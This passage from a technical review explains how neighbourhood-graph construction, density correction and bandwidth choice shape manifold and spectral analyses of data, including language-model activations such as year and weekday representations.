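Tenenbaum and colleagues replied that the same noise does no harm if the radius is between 4.3 and 4.6. To find such a radius without knowing the shape, they try many and plot two errors for each. The first is the fraction of points outside the largest connected piece, and the second is the fraction of the variance in path lengths that a two-dimensional arrangement fails to reproduce. On the noisy roll, the second error is 0.25 at a radius of 5 and at most 0.01 between 3.5 and 4.6. With 1,000 points, the procedure works until the noise exceeds about 12% of the gap between layers of the roll.

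The reply is convincing for the Swiss roll. But the second error approaches zero only for shapes that can be flattened into two dimensions without stretching, which excludes spheres, for example. So the procedure replaces an assumption about the radius with a weaker one about the shape.

A single shortcut in a neighbour graph can badly distort the distances measured along it. Suppose a graph links a hundred points along a curve, one for each year from 1900 to 1999, with consecutive years one step apart, and one extra edge, three steps long, joins 1920 to 1980. This edge shortens 1,946 of the 4,950 pairwise distances. If the analyst ranks the years by their path length from 1900, 1980 ties with 1923, and the Kendall rank correlation with the calendar (1 for identical order, about 0 for unrelated orders) falls from 1 to 0.38.

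Shortcuts also appear in graphs built from neural networks. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) studies world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. It plans routes using path lengths through a mutual kNN graph of their internal states. One test environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, so the true layout is known. The default graph (5,000 points, k = 15) had no edges through the wall, and neither did graphs with k = 5 or 10. Five other combinations of k and sample size did produce edges through the wall, and planning got worse on one set of tasks with those five graphs and no others. The paper cautions that changing the sample also changes other things, such as how well the points cover the rooms.

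Shortcuts are not always longer than good edges, so deleting the longest edges may not remove them. *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg, 2024) instead compares the neighbours of each edge's endpoints. For an edge between x and y, it computes how far, on average, the other neighbours of x would have to move to reach the positions of the other neighbours of y, counting each edge as one step. The curvature of the edge is 1 minus this distance. In a well-connected region the two sets of neighbours overlap, and the curvature is close to 1. If the two sets are connected only through the edge between x and y, each neighbour of x has to move to x, then to y, then to a neighbour of y, which is three steps, so the curvature is −2.

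Some good edges also have very negative curvature, so the method first sets aside every edge with curvature that negative, then restores those whose endpoints are still connected by a short path through the remaining edges. Saidi and colleagues prove that the curvature of shortcuts is at most −1 with probability approaching 1 as the noise shrinks to zero. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) confirms that edge length alone does not reliably separate shortcuts from good edges, and finds that using this curvature without the restoration step often misclassifies edges too.

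### What the normalised cut measures on each graph

Even without shortcuts or broken pieces, the type of graph can change the answer. Spectral clustering into two groups approximately minimises a quantity called the normalised cut. For a set of points U and the remaining points U′, let cut(U, U′) be the total weight of the edges between them, and let vol(U) be the sum of the degrees of the points in U. Then

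NCut(U, U′) = cut(U, U′) · (1/vol(U) + 1/vol(U′))

A low value means that few edges cross between the groups and that neither group is very small. Maier, von Luxburg and Hein (2011), in *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction*, worked out what this quantity converges to as the sample grows. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The n points are an independent sample from a density p in d dimensions. The density is positive on a bounded region with a smooth boundary, has upper and lower bounds there, and is twice differentiable with a bounded gradient inside.
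2. A flat surface S (a line if d = 2) splits the region into two sides, H⁺ and H⁻, each with positive probability, and is not tangent to the boundary.
3. The neighbourhoods shrink, but slowly. On the radius graph, r → 0 and nr^(d+1)/log n → ∞. On the kNN graph, k/n → 0 and k/log n → ∞, or k/√(n log n) → ∞ if d = 1.

Then, after rescaling, the cut and the volumes converge with probability 1 to the limits below, and the normalised cut converges to the same combination of those limits. Rescaling divides the cut by n²r^(d+1) and each volume by n²r^d, with (k/n)^(1/d) in place of r on the kNN graph. The edges are unweighted, and η_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions.

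| | kNN graph | Radius graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cut along S | 2η_(d−1) / ((d+1) η_d^(1+1/d)) · ∫_S p^(1−1/d) ds | 2η_(d−1) / (d+1) · ∫_S p² ds |
| Volume of side H | ∫_H p dx | η_d · ∫_H p² dx |

Which cut is best depends on the powers of p, not on the constants. These powers come from counting edges. On a radius graph, the number of points within r of a small patch of S is proportional to npr, and each has about npr^d neighbours, some of them across S. The product is proportional to n²p²r^(d+1), which gives the power 2. On a kNN graph, the distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to (k/(np))^(1/d). Substituting this for r multiplies p² by p^(−(d+1)/d), which leaves p^(1−1/d). Each point on a kNN graph has about k neighbours whatever the density, so the volume is proportional to the number of points.

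In two dimensions, the kNN cut depends on density raised to the power 1/2. If two cuts have equal length but the second passes through a region a quarter as dense, the second has half the value of the first on the kNN graph and a sixteenth on the radius graph. The radius graph therefore favours cuts through sparse regions much more strongly, even if one of the groups ends up small. In one dimension, the kNN cut does not depend on density.

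The complete graph with Gaussian weights has the same powers as the radius graph. A kNN graph with Gaussian weights can behave like the radius graph or like the unweighted kNN graph, depending on the bandwidth.

### Two graphs, two clusterings of the same sample

The theorem describes a cut fixed in advance, so Maier and colleagues also tested cuts found by an algorithm, running normalised spectral clustering on samples of 2,000 points. The algorithm had to divide points from three overlapping Gaussian clusters into two groups. They used a symmetric kNN graph with k = 30 in one dimension and 150 in two. They set the radius of the radius graph to the average distance to the k-th neighbour, so that the two graphs had a similar scale. The table gives the fraction of points on which two clusterings disagree, after matching the labels as well as possible.

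| | kNN graph, different samples | Radius graph, different samples | kNN against radius graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.346 |
| Two dimensions | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.49 |

With two groups, the disagreement can't exceed 0.5, so the two-dimensional clusterings are almost as different as they could be. The two-dimensional data has three clusters, with weights of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, and the smallest is also the tightest. By the formulas above, the best cut of the radius graph separates the small cluster from the rest, because the gap next to it is very sparse. The best cut of the kNN graph goes through the denser gap on the other side of the middle cluster, which gives more balanced groups.

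Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Gaussians in one dimension, because one could object that dividing three clusters into two groups has no right answer. Over 100 samples, the two graphs again produced different boundaries, each where the theory predicted.

Each graph gives nearly the same clustering on every new sample, and the results were also stable over a range of k and r. So getting the same clusters from fresh data isn't evidence that they are independent of the graph. This matters for the SAE feature clusters that Engels and colleagues found. For Mistral 7B, they joined features whose similarity exceeded a threshold, which amounts to building a radius graph with angle as the distance. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes data that fill all d dimensions. Maier and colleagues also say they have little intuition about when the two limits lead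 to different clusters in practice.

### Continuous k-nearest neighbours

Berry and Sauer (2016), in *Consistent Manifold Representation for Topological Data Analysis*, proposed a graph that copes with uneven density. Their continuous k-nearest neighbours (CkNN) rule joins x and y if

d(x, y) < δ √(d(x, x_k) · d(y, y_k))

where x_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of x, y_k is that of y, and δ is a number the analyst can vary continuously. The rule measures each distance relative to the local spacing of the points. In the seven-point example with k = 1, the spacing is 1 in the dense group and 4 in the sparse one. Adjacent points within either group get an edge as soon as δ exceeds 1, but the edge from 3 to 7 needs δ above 4/√(1 · 4) = 2. Any δ between 1 and 2 recovers both groups.

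Berry and Sauer prove that this is the only rule of its kind with a consistent geometry. Consider all unweighted graphs that join x and y when d(x, y) < δ√(ρ(x)ρ(y)), for some local scale ρ. Let q be the sampling density and m the dimension of the manifold. As the sample grows, the unnormalised graph Laplacian converges, up to a constant, to an operator that depends on q and ρ. For this operator to be the Laplacian of the manifold with its squared lengths multiplied by some factor φ, two equations have to hold:

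1/φ = qρ^(m+2) and φ^((m−2)/2) = q²ρ^(m+2)

The only solution is ρ = q^(−1/m), with φ = q^(2/m). The distance to the k-th neighbour is roughly proportional to q^(−1/m), so the analyst can use it for ρ without knowing q or m.

Because of the factor φ, CkNN preserves the pieces of a shape but not its distances. It multiplies lengths by q^(1/m), which stretches densely sampled regions. On a curve, where m = 1, the length between two points becomes the fraction of the sample between them. If an analyst collects ten times as many sentences about the 1990s as about the 1900s, the 1990s take up ten times as much of the curve. Correcting for density requires weighted edges, which the analyst chooses in a later step.

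The proof shows that on compact (closed and bounded) manifolds, the graph's connected pieces converge to those of the manifold. Berry and Sauer only conjecture that this extends to non-compact manifolds and to holes. They note that radius and ordinary kNN graphs also find the right topology on compact manifolds with enough data, so CkNN's advantage there is efficiency. In their example of 120 points on a large sparse ring and a small dense one, no single radius shows both holes, but one CkNN graph does. The analyst still has to choose δ, and Berry and Sauer suggest a value from the widest range over which the pieces and holes don't change. CkNN doesn't specifically address folds, because it still measures straight-line distance through the full space.

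### Putting the years of a century in order

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used a kNN graph to test whether a language model represents years in order along a curve. They took activations for the years 1900 to 1999 from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, used an SAE to isolate the part that represents years, as Engels and colleagues had done, and scaled each vector to length 1. They built a kNN graph with K = 10, the smallest value that kept it connected, and ranked the points by path length from the average for 1900. The ranking's correlation with calendar order is 0.97 by Kendall's measure and above 0.99 by Spearman's.

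The theory behind the test treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years with the number of years between. It rests on two hypotheses:

1. Each value z corresponds to exactly one unit vector φ(z), and the correspondence is continuous. The vectors then form a shape with the same topology as the concept, so an interval becomes a curve and a cycle becomes a loop.
2. For nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors is a smooth function g of the squared distance between the values, and g decreases at zero.

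From these, Modell and colleagues prove that if η is a path through the values and γ is the matching path through the vectors, their lengths are proportional:

length(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · length(η)

The proof starts with two values a short distance s apart. Their cosine is g(s²), which is about 1 + g′(0)s². Since ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos θ for unit vectors, their vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) · s apart. Adding up many short steps gives the theorem. The proof needs the cosine to be meaningful only locally, which is also why a neighbourhood graph is suitable.

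The rank correlation tests only the order. To test the distances, Modell and colleagues compared path lengths through the graph with the number of years between points. They found no regular linear relationship, because recent years were further apart in the graph. They then measured the distance between years on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, and the Pearson correlation with path length was 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are 5.8 times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. They chose this scale after the first one had failed, so the close fit is better read as a description of the curve than as a successful prediction. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, they had proposed a circular distance at the start, and its correlation with path length was 0.97.

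Choosing the smallest K that connects the graph is a sensible way to limit shortcuts, and von Luxburg gives similar advice. But it assumes that the shape is in one piece, so the analysis cannot show that a model stores, say, the war years separately. The most isolated points also determine K for all the others, so a few outliers can add extra edges, and possibly shortcuts, everywhere else.

The rule suits ordering points along a curve better than finding clusters. Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, studied clusters defined as separate regions of high density. A k of order log n is enough to connect the points within each cluster, but the k that maximises the probability of identifying a cluster is proportional to n. A larger k makes a cluster less likely to split by chance, and does no harm until edges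 reach the next cluster. A large k is riskier on a folded curve, where the next fold may be much closer than a separate cluster would be.

For the years, the high rank correlation is good evidence that the graph had no serious shortcuts, since a single shortcut in the earlier example lowered the Kendall correlation to 0.38. But this check requires knowing the right order. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that kNN graphs are prone to short-circuits that cause "enormous errors" in the estimated distances, and that analysts often have to prune the graph by hand. Anyone can see which edges look wrong in a graph of years. But for emotions, which the paper mentions as a concept with no obvious distance to start from, an analyst who prunes edges is partly deciding what shape the graph will have.

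### Latent functional maps

Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, use a kNN graph for a different purpose, which is to compare two networks or translate between them. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of activations from each network and build a symmetric kNN graph on each, usually with angle as the distance.
2. Compute the lowest eigenvectors of each graph's symmetric Laplacian, typically 50, so that a short list of coefficients describes any smooth function on the graph.
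3. Choose functions that should match in the two networks, such as the distance to a few inputs known to correspond, called anchors.
4. Find the matrix C that best converts the coefficients of these functions in one network into those in the other, with penalties that favour maps consistent with both Laplacians.

A test on two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, used graphs built from 2,000 words and measured how well the other 18,000 could be matched across the two spaces. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct word in the list of matches. With only five anchors, a rotation fitted to the correspondences from the functional map scored 0.99, while one fitted directly to the anchors scored 0.01. Since the test words were not in the graphs, this is strong evidence that the low eigenvectors captured something the two embeddings share.

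The results depend on how the analyst builds the graph and how many eigenvectors they use. When Fumero and colleagues rotated embeddings of handwritten digits and added increasing noise, graphs based on angle were more robust than graphs based on Euclidean distance. In the word test, the score rose above 0.6 only with more than 25 eigenvectors. Fumero and colleagues call finding the right number without extensive experimentation an open problem.

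They chose k using theoretical bounds that depend on the dimension of the manifold. They didn't know that dimension, so they used an upper bound, the dimension of the whole activation space, and typically set k = 300 for graphs of a few thousand points. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses the same type of graph to present the framework.

In a graph of 3,000 points, 300 neighbours are a tenth of the sample. On CIFAR-100, one of their image data sets, a balanced sample of that size has 30 images from each of the 100 classes, so at least 271 of every image's 300 nearest neighbours belong to other classes. Such a graph can show which classes are near each other, but it shows very little about the shape of any one class. That is enough to match two networks, especially since both graphs are equally coarse. Someone looking for a circle of weekdays or a curve of years would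 need much smaller neighbourhoods.

The graph also affects what counts as a difference between networks. Fumero and colleagues took the activations of an image classifier and moved one class progressively further from the others, in a direction that kept it linearly separable. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity score based on inner products between all pairs of points, fell as the class moved, while the score from functional maps stayed high. That stability is roughly what one would expect from a kNN graph, since moving an already separate class further away changes few of the neighbour lists. Fumero and colleagues consider it an advantage because the move doesn't affect classification, but an analyst who cares how far apart the classes are would want the score to fall.

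## Setting the bandwidth and correcting for sampling density

To complete the graph, the analyst must still choose a bandwidth and decide whether to correct for uneven sampling. Either choice can change the eigenvectors a great deal, even if every edge is sensible. Most guidance on both choices comes from theorems about the limit of the graph Laplacian as the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks.

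### The Laplace–Beltrami operator

The limit in these theorems is usually some version of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, Δ, which acts on functions on a smooth shape. At each point, it takes the difference between the function's average over a small surrounding patch and its value at the point, then divides by the squared radius of the patch. On a curve, this is the second derivative with respect to distance along the curve, up to a constant factor. If the curve is closed, the eigenfunctions of Δ are a constant followed by sines and cosines that complete one, two or more full waves around it. Using the first sine and cosine as coordinates places the points on a circle, spaced by their distance along the curve.

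Δ depends only on distances within the shape, so it is the same for a flat sheet and for that sheet rolled into a spiral. This makes it a natural target for analysts who want the geometry of a representation manifold regardless of how it bends through activation space. The random-walk Laplacian L_rw does not in general approach −Δ, even though it makes a similar comparison by subtracting the weighted average over a point's neighbours from the value at the point.

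### Three Laplacians with three limits

Hein, Audibert and von Luxburg (2007), in *Graph Laplacians and their convergence on random neighborhood graphs*, worked out the limits of all three forms of the graph Laplacian. The points are an independent random sample of size n from an m-dimensional shape with sampling density p, and affinity depends only on distance divided by a bandwidth h. Suppose h → 0 and nh^(m+2)/log n → ∞. (L_sym needs a stronger condition, with m + 4 in place of m + 2.) Then, away from any edge of the shape and up to constant factors:

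- L_rw f → −(Δf + 2∇f·∇log p)
- L f → −p(Δf + 2∇f·∇log p)
- L_sym f → −√p (Δg + 2∇g·∇log p), where g = f/√p

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, which points in the direction f rises fastest. If p is constant, its gradient is zero and all three limits are −Δf, up to a constant. Otherwise all three differ, and none is −Δf.

The extra term in the first limit is a drift. A random walker steps from point to point, choosing each neighbour with a probability proportional to its affinity. If the points are denser on one side, the walker has more neighbours there and tends to move that way. Hein and colleagues illustrate the effect with 2,500 points from a standard Gaussian in the plane and the function f = x₁ + x₂ − 4. The graph of f is a tilted plane, so Δf is zero everywhere, yet the limit of L_rw f is 2(x₁ + x₂), which is 4 at (1, 1). The unnormalised Laplacian multiplies this limit by the density,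 so its values approach zero far from the centre.

Despite their different formulas, L and L_rw have the same Dirichlet energy in the limit, the integral of |∇f|²p², as García Trillos and colleagues set out. They differ in the weight used to fix the size of f, which is p for L and p² for L_rw. With either one, a steep change adds more to the energy where points are dense than where they are sparse, so the low eigenvectors change mostly in sparse regions. The symmetric form does not give zero for a constant function, so an analyst should divide each entry of its eigenvectors by the square root of the point's degree before plotting them.

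The condition on h means that the number of neighbours each point has, about nh^m, must grow faster than (log n)/h². The Laplacian needs this many neighbours to be accurate at each point for a given function, because it divides small differences by h², which magnifies any randomness in the average over neighbours. García Trillos and colleagues show that the eigenvectors converge under a weaker condition, close to what it takes to keep the graph connected. Their theorem applies to shapes of two or more dimensions, so it doesn't cover curves.

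### Which way a kNN graph drifts

Hein and colleagues assume one bandwidth for the whole data set, and a kNN graph has no such thing, because its neighbourhoods are wider where points are sparse. Ting, Huang and Jordan (2010), in *An Analysis of the Convergence of Graph Laplacians*, proved a theorem that covers both. They let the affinity between x and y be

w_x(y) · K(‖y − x‖ / (h · r_x(y)))

where K is a fixed profile that vanishes at large distances, r is a local radius and w is an extra weight. If h → 0 and nh^(m+2)/log n → ∞, then up to a constant

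L_rw f → −r² (Δf + 2∇f·(∇log p + ∇w/w + (m + 2)∇r/r))

The gradients describe how w and r change as y moves away from x. So more points, heavier edges or wider neighbourhoods in some direction can push the walker that way.

On a radius graph, r and w are constant and the formula gives the result of Hein and colleagues. On a symmetric kNN graph, the local radius for two points is the larger of their two distances to a k-th neighbour. That distance is proportional to p^(−1/m). The larger of the two only changes when y moves towards sparser regions, so on average over both directions it changes half as fast, and ∇r/r = −∇log p/(2m). Substituting this gives

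L_rw f → −p^(−2/m) (Δf + (1 − 2/m)∇f·∇log p)

The drift vanishes on a surface, where m = 2. On a curve it reverses and pushes the walker away from dense regions, which Ting and colleagues call surprising. This happens because points on the sparse side have wide neighbourhoods, so they connect to x from further away. Those long edges outweigh the larger number of short ones on the dense side.

For a curve, m = 1 and the expression after the minus sign in the formula equals (1/p)(f′/p)′, which is the second derivative of f with respect to the fraction of the sample passed so far. An unweighted kNN graph therefore spaces the points along a curve by rank, regardless of the distances between them. Berry and Sauer's continuous version does the same. All points on a kNN graph also have about the same degree in the limit, so the choice among the three Laplacians matters little.

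Since h is proportional to (k/n)^(1/m), the bandwidth condition requires k to grow faster than n^(2/3) on a curve. For the years, Modell and colleagues used the smallest k that keeps the graph connected, which grows only about as fast as log n. Their test used path lengths, which don't depend on this theorem, but the theorem wouldn't support a spectral analysis of the same graph.

Ting and colleagues also show how much the factor in front can matter. They sampled a curved surface densely in the middle and sparsely near the edge, a case most methods handle well. On the kNN graph the drift is zero, but the factor, 1/p, is large near the edge, and the resulting picture was badly distorted. Multiplying each edge's weight by the square root of the product of the estimated densities at its two endpoints mostly corrected the distortion.

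### The diffusion-maps correction

Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, introduced a correction with a single adjustable number α, which sets how much the density counts. The procedure starts from affinities with one bandwidth for all points, such as Gaussian ones:

1. Compute each point's degree dᵢ, which is roughly proportional to the density there.
2. Replace each affinity wᵢⱼ by wᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ)^α.
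3. Compute the degrees of the new affinities, and use them to form L_rw as usual.

The limit takes only a few lines to derive. Averaging a function g over a small neighbourhood changes it from g to about g + ε(Δg + ωg), where ε is proportional to the squared bandwidth and ω depends on how the shape curves. Step 2 divides out the density α times, so the new affinities act as if the density were q = p^(1−α). The weighted average of f over the neighbours of a point is then a ratio:

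(fq + ε(Δ(fq) + ωfq)) / (q + ε(Δq + ωq)) ≈ f + ε(Δ(fq) − fΔq)/q

The curvature terms cancel. By the product rule, Δ(fq) = qΔf + 2∇f·∇q + fΔq, so the last fraction is Δf + 2∇f·∇q/q. Since log q = (1 − α)log p, the limit of L_rw f, apart from its sign and a constant, is

Δf + 2(1 − α)∇f·∇log p

Setting α = 0 applies no correction, while α = 1 removes the density and leaves only Δ. Coifman and Lafon tested both values on three closed curves with uneven sampling. With α = 0, plotting the first two eigenvectors produced figures with corners where the points were dense. With α = 1, each plot was a perfect circle, with the points spaced by their distance along the original curve.

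For example, if the density doubles with every unit of length, ∇log p is log 2, or about 0.69, and the drift is 2(1 − α) times that. The last column of the table uses the same formulas to give the share of the first coordinate's range that the first fifty years take up, in the limit of a large sample, on a curve of years from 1900 to 1999. Each year takes up equal length on the curve, and the sample grows steadily denser along it, ending ten times as dense as it began.

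| Graph | Drift where density doubles per unit length | Share of the range for 1900–1949 |
|---|---|---|
| One bandwidth, α = 0 | 1.39 | 70% |
| One bandwidth, α = 1/2 | 0.69 | 60% |
| One bandwidth, α = 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Symmetric kNN | −0.69 | 14% |

The two most common defaults err in opposite directions. A Gaussian or radius graph without correction squeezes the well-sampled years together, while a kNN graph stretches them over most of the axis, partly because of the factor 1/p² in front of its limit. Depending on the graph, an analyst might conclude that the model devotes more room to the early years or far more room to the late ones, although the model was constructed to treat all years alike.

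### When density is a nuisance and when it is the signal

Hein and colleagues give the example of a laser scanner that collects points from the surface of an object. The density of the points depends on where the scanner stood, so anyone interested in the object should correct for its effect. They contrast this with classification from a few labelled examples, which usually assumes that the boundaries between classes run through sparse regions, so the drift is useful. On a sphere whose poles are four times as densely sampled as its equator, the uncorrected diffusion turns a function that changes gradually from pole to pole into nearly a step at the equator. Spectral clustering relies on the same behaviour, and with α = 1 it would divide the sphere by its geometry alone.

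In some physical systems, the density contains information about the system's energy. Coifman and Lafon consider a particle that rolls downhill in an energy landscape U while random forces jostle it. In the long run, its positions have a density p proportional to e^(−U), so dense regions are valleys of low energy. The operator that describes its motion is Δf − ∇f·∇U, which equals Δf + ∇f·∇log p. Setting α = 1/2 gives this operator in the limit and so recovers the particle's dynamics, while α = 1 would remove the effect of U.

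No value of α is correct in general, because the right choice depends on what produced the sampling density. For activations, the density often results from the analyst's own decisions.

### Bandwidth as a trade between bias and noise

A wide bandwidth averages over a region large enough for the function and the shape to curve, which biases the result. A narrow one averages over few points, which makes it noisy. Cheng and Wu (2021), in *Eigen-convergence of Gaussian kernelized graph Laplacian by manifold heat interpolation*, measured both errors for Gaussian affinities. Let ε be the squared bandwidth. The error in the Dirichlet energy of a smooth function is at most of order

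ε + √(log n / (nε^(m/2)))

and the error in the Laplacian at each point is at most of order

ε + √(log n / (nε^(m/2+1)))

The first term in each line is the bias and the second is the noise. Setting them equal in the first formula and ignoring the logarithm gives ε = n^(−1/(m/2+2)), and the eigenvalue error shrinks at that rate. The eigenvector error depends on the pointwise error, so it is smallest at a somewhat wider bandwidth, ε = n^(−1/(m/2+3)), and shrinks at that rate instead. An analyst who tunes the bandwidth for eigenvalues gets slightly less accurate eigenvectors than necessary.

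The table gives these rates for n = 1,000, without constants or logarithms. The values show how quickly the rates worsen as the dimension increases, but they are not error estimates.

| Dimension of the shape | Eigenvalues, n^(−1/(m/2+2)) | Eigenvectors, n^(−1/(m/2+3)) | Factor of extra data to halve the eigenvalue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 128 |

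The convergence rates depend on the dimension of the shape, so having 4,096 activation coordinates does not in itself make them worse. But Cheng and Wu assume that the points lie exactly on a smooth closed shape, with no noise and no edge, and are sampled independently from a density bounded away from zero. They also assume either even sampling or the α = 1 correction. Their rates hold for a fixed number of the lowest eigenvectors.

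Noise sets a lower limit on the bandwidth. Coifman and Lafon calculate that the approximation holds only while the bandwidth is larger than the distance by which points stray from the shape. In activations, everything about a sentence other than the concept being studied contributes to that distance. The bandwidth must also be smaller than the distance to the next fold of the shape, because a larger one creates shortcuts between folds. There may be no bandwidth that meets both conditions.

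The bounds can be very pessimistic. Akwei, Atkins and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence, optimization and stability of singular eigenmaps*, drew 5,000 random points from an interval of length 2 and joined those within 0.01 of each other. Their bound allowed an error of about 14 in the second derivative, while the plotted eigenvectors were off by only about 0.1. They conjecture that the low eigenvectors converge for much narrower bandwidths than pointwise theorems permit. They also sampled from Gaussian and exponential distributions, whose tails contain long stretches with almost no points. The curves from repeated samples resembled one another but differed considerably from the predicted ones, so agreement between samples doesn't prove accuracy here either.

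### Letting the data choose the bandwidth

Most users set the bandwidth by hand. The usual statistical alternative, cross-validation, tries each setting on part of the data and scores it on the rest. Asta (2021), in *Non-Parametric Manifold Learning*, points out that this fails for estimating distances along a manifold, because there are many points but usually only one independent network of them. Cross-validation also lacks an obvious score here, since the true Laplacian is unknown.

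Chazal, Giulini and Michel (2016), in *Data driven estimation of Laplace-Beltrami operator*, get around this by comparing bandwidths with one another. Their method, for the unnormalised Laplacian, adapts a general statistical technique known as Lepski's method:

1. Choose a function f on the points and a list of candidate bandwidths h.
2. Compute the Laplacian of f with each bandwidth.
3. Take the noise at bandwidth h to be V(h), which is proportional to 1/(nh^(m+2)).
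4. Estimate the bias at h by comparing its result with that of every narrower bandwidth h′. From each squared difference, subtract a·V(h′) to allow for noise, and keep the largest remainder, or zero if none is positive.
5. Select the h for which the estimated bias plus b·V(h) is smallest.

Narrow bandwidths have little bias, so if a wide bandwidth gives an estimate that differs from a narrow one's by more than noise can explain, the wide one is probably biased. Chazal and colleagues prove that with high probability the selected bandwidth does almost as well as the best one on the list, and that the average error shrinks as n^(−1/(m+4)), the same rate earlier work achieved with bandwidths fixed in advance.

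This is progress on choosing h, but the procedure needs a lot of information. The analyst has to know the dimension m, which sets the noise formula, and the shape must have no edge. To choose the constants a and b, the analyst uses a heuristic. They set the two equal, lower them from a large value until the selected bandwidth suddenly jumps, then keep that value for a and double b. The demonstration used a million evenly distributed points on a sphere, and another thousand to measure the differences between bandwidths.

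The most awkward requirement is the function f, because the selected bandwidth suits that function and an analyst looking for eigenvectors does not have them yet. Chazal and colleagues leave the spectrum to future work. Self-tuning graphs set a separate bandwidth for each point from the distance to its k-th neighbour, which replaces the choice of h with a choice of k. Ting and colleagues show that these graphs have the same limit as symmetric kNN graphs, so they have the same reversed drift on curves.

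### Small samples and prompt templates

When activations come from ordinary text, their sampling density follows word frequency, so common values of a concept supply far more points than rare ones. When they come from prompt templates, such as "Let's meet on" followed by a day, the analyst sets the density by choosing how many prompts to write for each value. In both cases, the density is weak evidence about the shape inside the model. For single-token activations, α = 1 is therefore a sensible default for recovering that shape, though it can't fill in stretches where rare words leave almost no points.

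The samples are also small. There are seven weekdays, and an analysis of ages from 1 to 99 or of 150 temperatures has 99 or 150 distinct values. Putting these numbers into the eigenvalue rate for a curve gives 0.46, 0.16 and 0.13, but the assumptions fail before the numbers matter:

- The values are not a random sample. Ages are whole numbers, and the analyst picks the range.
- Ages and temperatures have a lowest and a highest value, so the curve has ends. The theorems of Cheng and Wu and of Chazal and colleagues exclude these. Weekdays pass this test if they really form a loop.
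- Prompts that share a template are not independent. Twenty templates for each weekday give 140 points, but the twenty sets of seven may differ from one another in ways that have nothing to do with days.

Suppose an analyst writes fifty prompts for each of 99 ages, and the activations form 99 distinct clumps. Writing more prompts for the same ages makes the clumps denser without putting any points between them. If the bandwidth then shrinks as the theorems require, the graph eventually splits into 99 disconnected pieces, its Laplacian has 99 zero eigenvalues, and the method no longer recovers a curve. To recover one, the analyst has to keep the bandwidth wider than the gaps between neighbouring clumps, which assumes that the ages lie on a curve.

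Averaging the activations for each value changes what density means. With one point per value, the points are dense wherever the model places neighbouring values close together, so the density is part of the finding. In GPT-2, for example, the last two years of the century are 5.8 times as far apart as the first two on the scale that Modell and colleagues fitted. An unweighted kNN graph with k = 10 joins each year to about five years on either side almost regardless of these distances, so its eigenvectors would space the years nearly evenly and hide the pattern. Gaussian affinities with α = 0 would exaggerate the pattern because they stretch the sparse recent end. With α = 1 and a suitable bandwidth, the spacing should be close to the distances along the curve.

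If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, every Gaussian bandwidth gives the same eigenvectors, because the affinity between two days depends only on how many steps apart they are. But the gaps that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B range from 44 to 60 degrees, so the bandwidth matters. Assume again that the seven averages are equally far from the centre, and let the affinity be exp(−‖x − y‖²/t). When t is the squared radius of the ring, the closest neighbours have 1.6 times the affinity of the neighbours furthest apart. When t is a tenth of that, the ratio is 80, and the graph nearly breaks at its widest gap.

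Exact results can also replace the limit theorems. Akwei and colleagues prove that if n evenly spaced points on an interval are each joined only to the next, the eigenvectors of L_rw are exactly the cosines and sines of the continuous interval, for any n. The general error bound is uninformative here because each point has at most two neighbours. Joining the seven days of the week in order from Monday to Sunday gives such a graph, so its eigenvectors are smooth waves even with only seven points.

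## Reading the eigenvectors: waves, curves and circles that smoothness produces

After building the graph, the analyst plots two or three eigenvectors and names the resulting shape. Arches, horseshoes and loops appear in these plots of voting records, brain recordings, training runs and language model activations. Most of them arise just because nearby points in the data are more similar than distant ones. An analyst has to know how much of a shape the similarity of nearby points explains before reading anything more into it.

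### Why fading similarity gives waves

Suppose n points lie evenly around a circle, and the affinity between any two depends only on their separation, so wᵢⱼ = s(j − i), with s the same in both directions. Take a cosine wave that completes k cycles around the circle and multiply it by W. At point i, the result is

Σ_d s(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/n) = cos(2πki/n) · Σ_d s(d) cos(2πkd/n)

The sine terms cancel because s(d) = s(−d). The sum on the right is the same for every i, so W only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and for k = 1, plotting the two waves against each other gives a circle.

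The argument works for any s, and the form of s only decides which waves come first. If similarity fades gradually with separation, PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps both return the slowest waves first. If every second point were similar and adjacent points were not, the fastest wave would be among the first that PCA returns.

The symmetry only has to hold on average. Su-Chan Park (2025), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, studied physical systems on a ring or grid where no position is special, such as particles that multiply and vanish at random along a ring of 64 sites. Each snapshot is irregular, but the principal components of many snapshots are approximately waves, and the approximation improves with more snapshots.

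A line has ends, which break the symmetry. The eigenvectors are still waves, or close to them, but the ends change their frequencies and separate the pairs. The table compares three cases. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) solves the last one, where affinity falls exponentially, by a factor of e over the length of the line.

| Affinity | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Plot |
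|---|---|---|---|
| Any, around a circle, fading with separation | 1 wave | 1 wave, shifted by a quarter | Circle |
| Edges between neighbours on a path | 0.5 of a wave | 1 wave | Parabola |
| Exponential fading along a line | 0.58 of a wave | 1.02 waves | Horseshoe |

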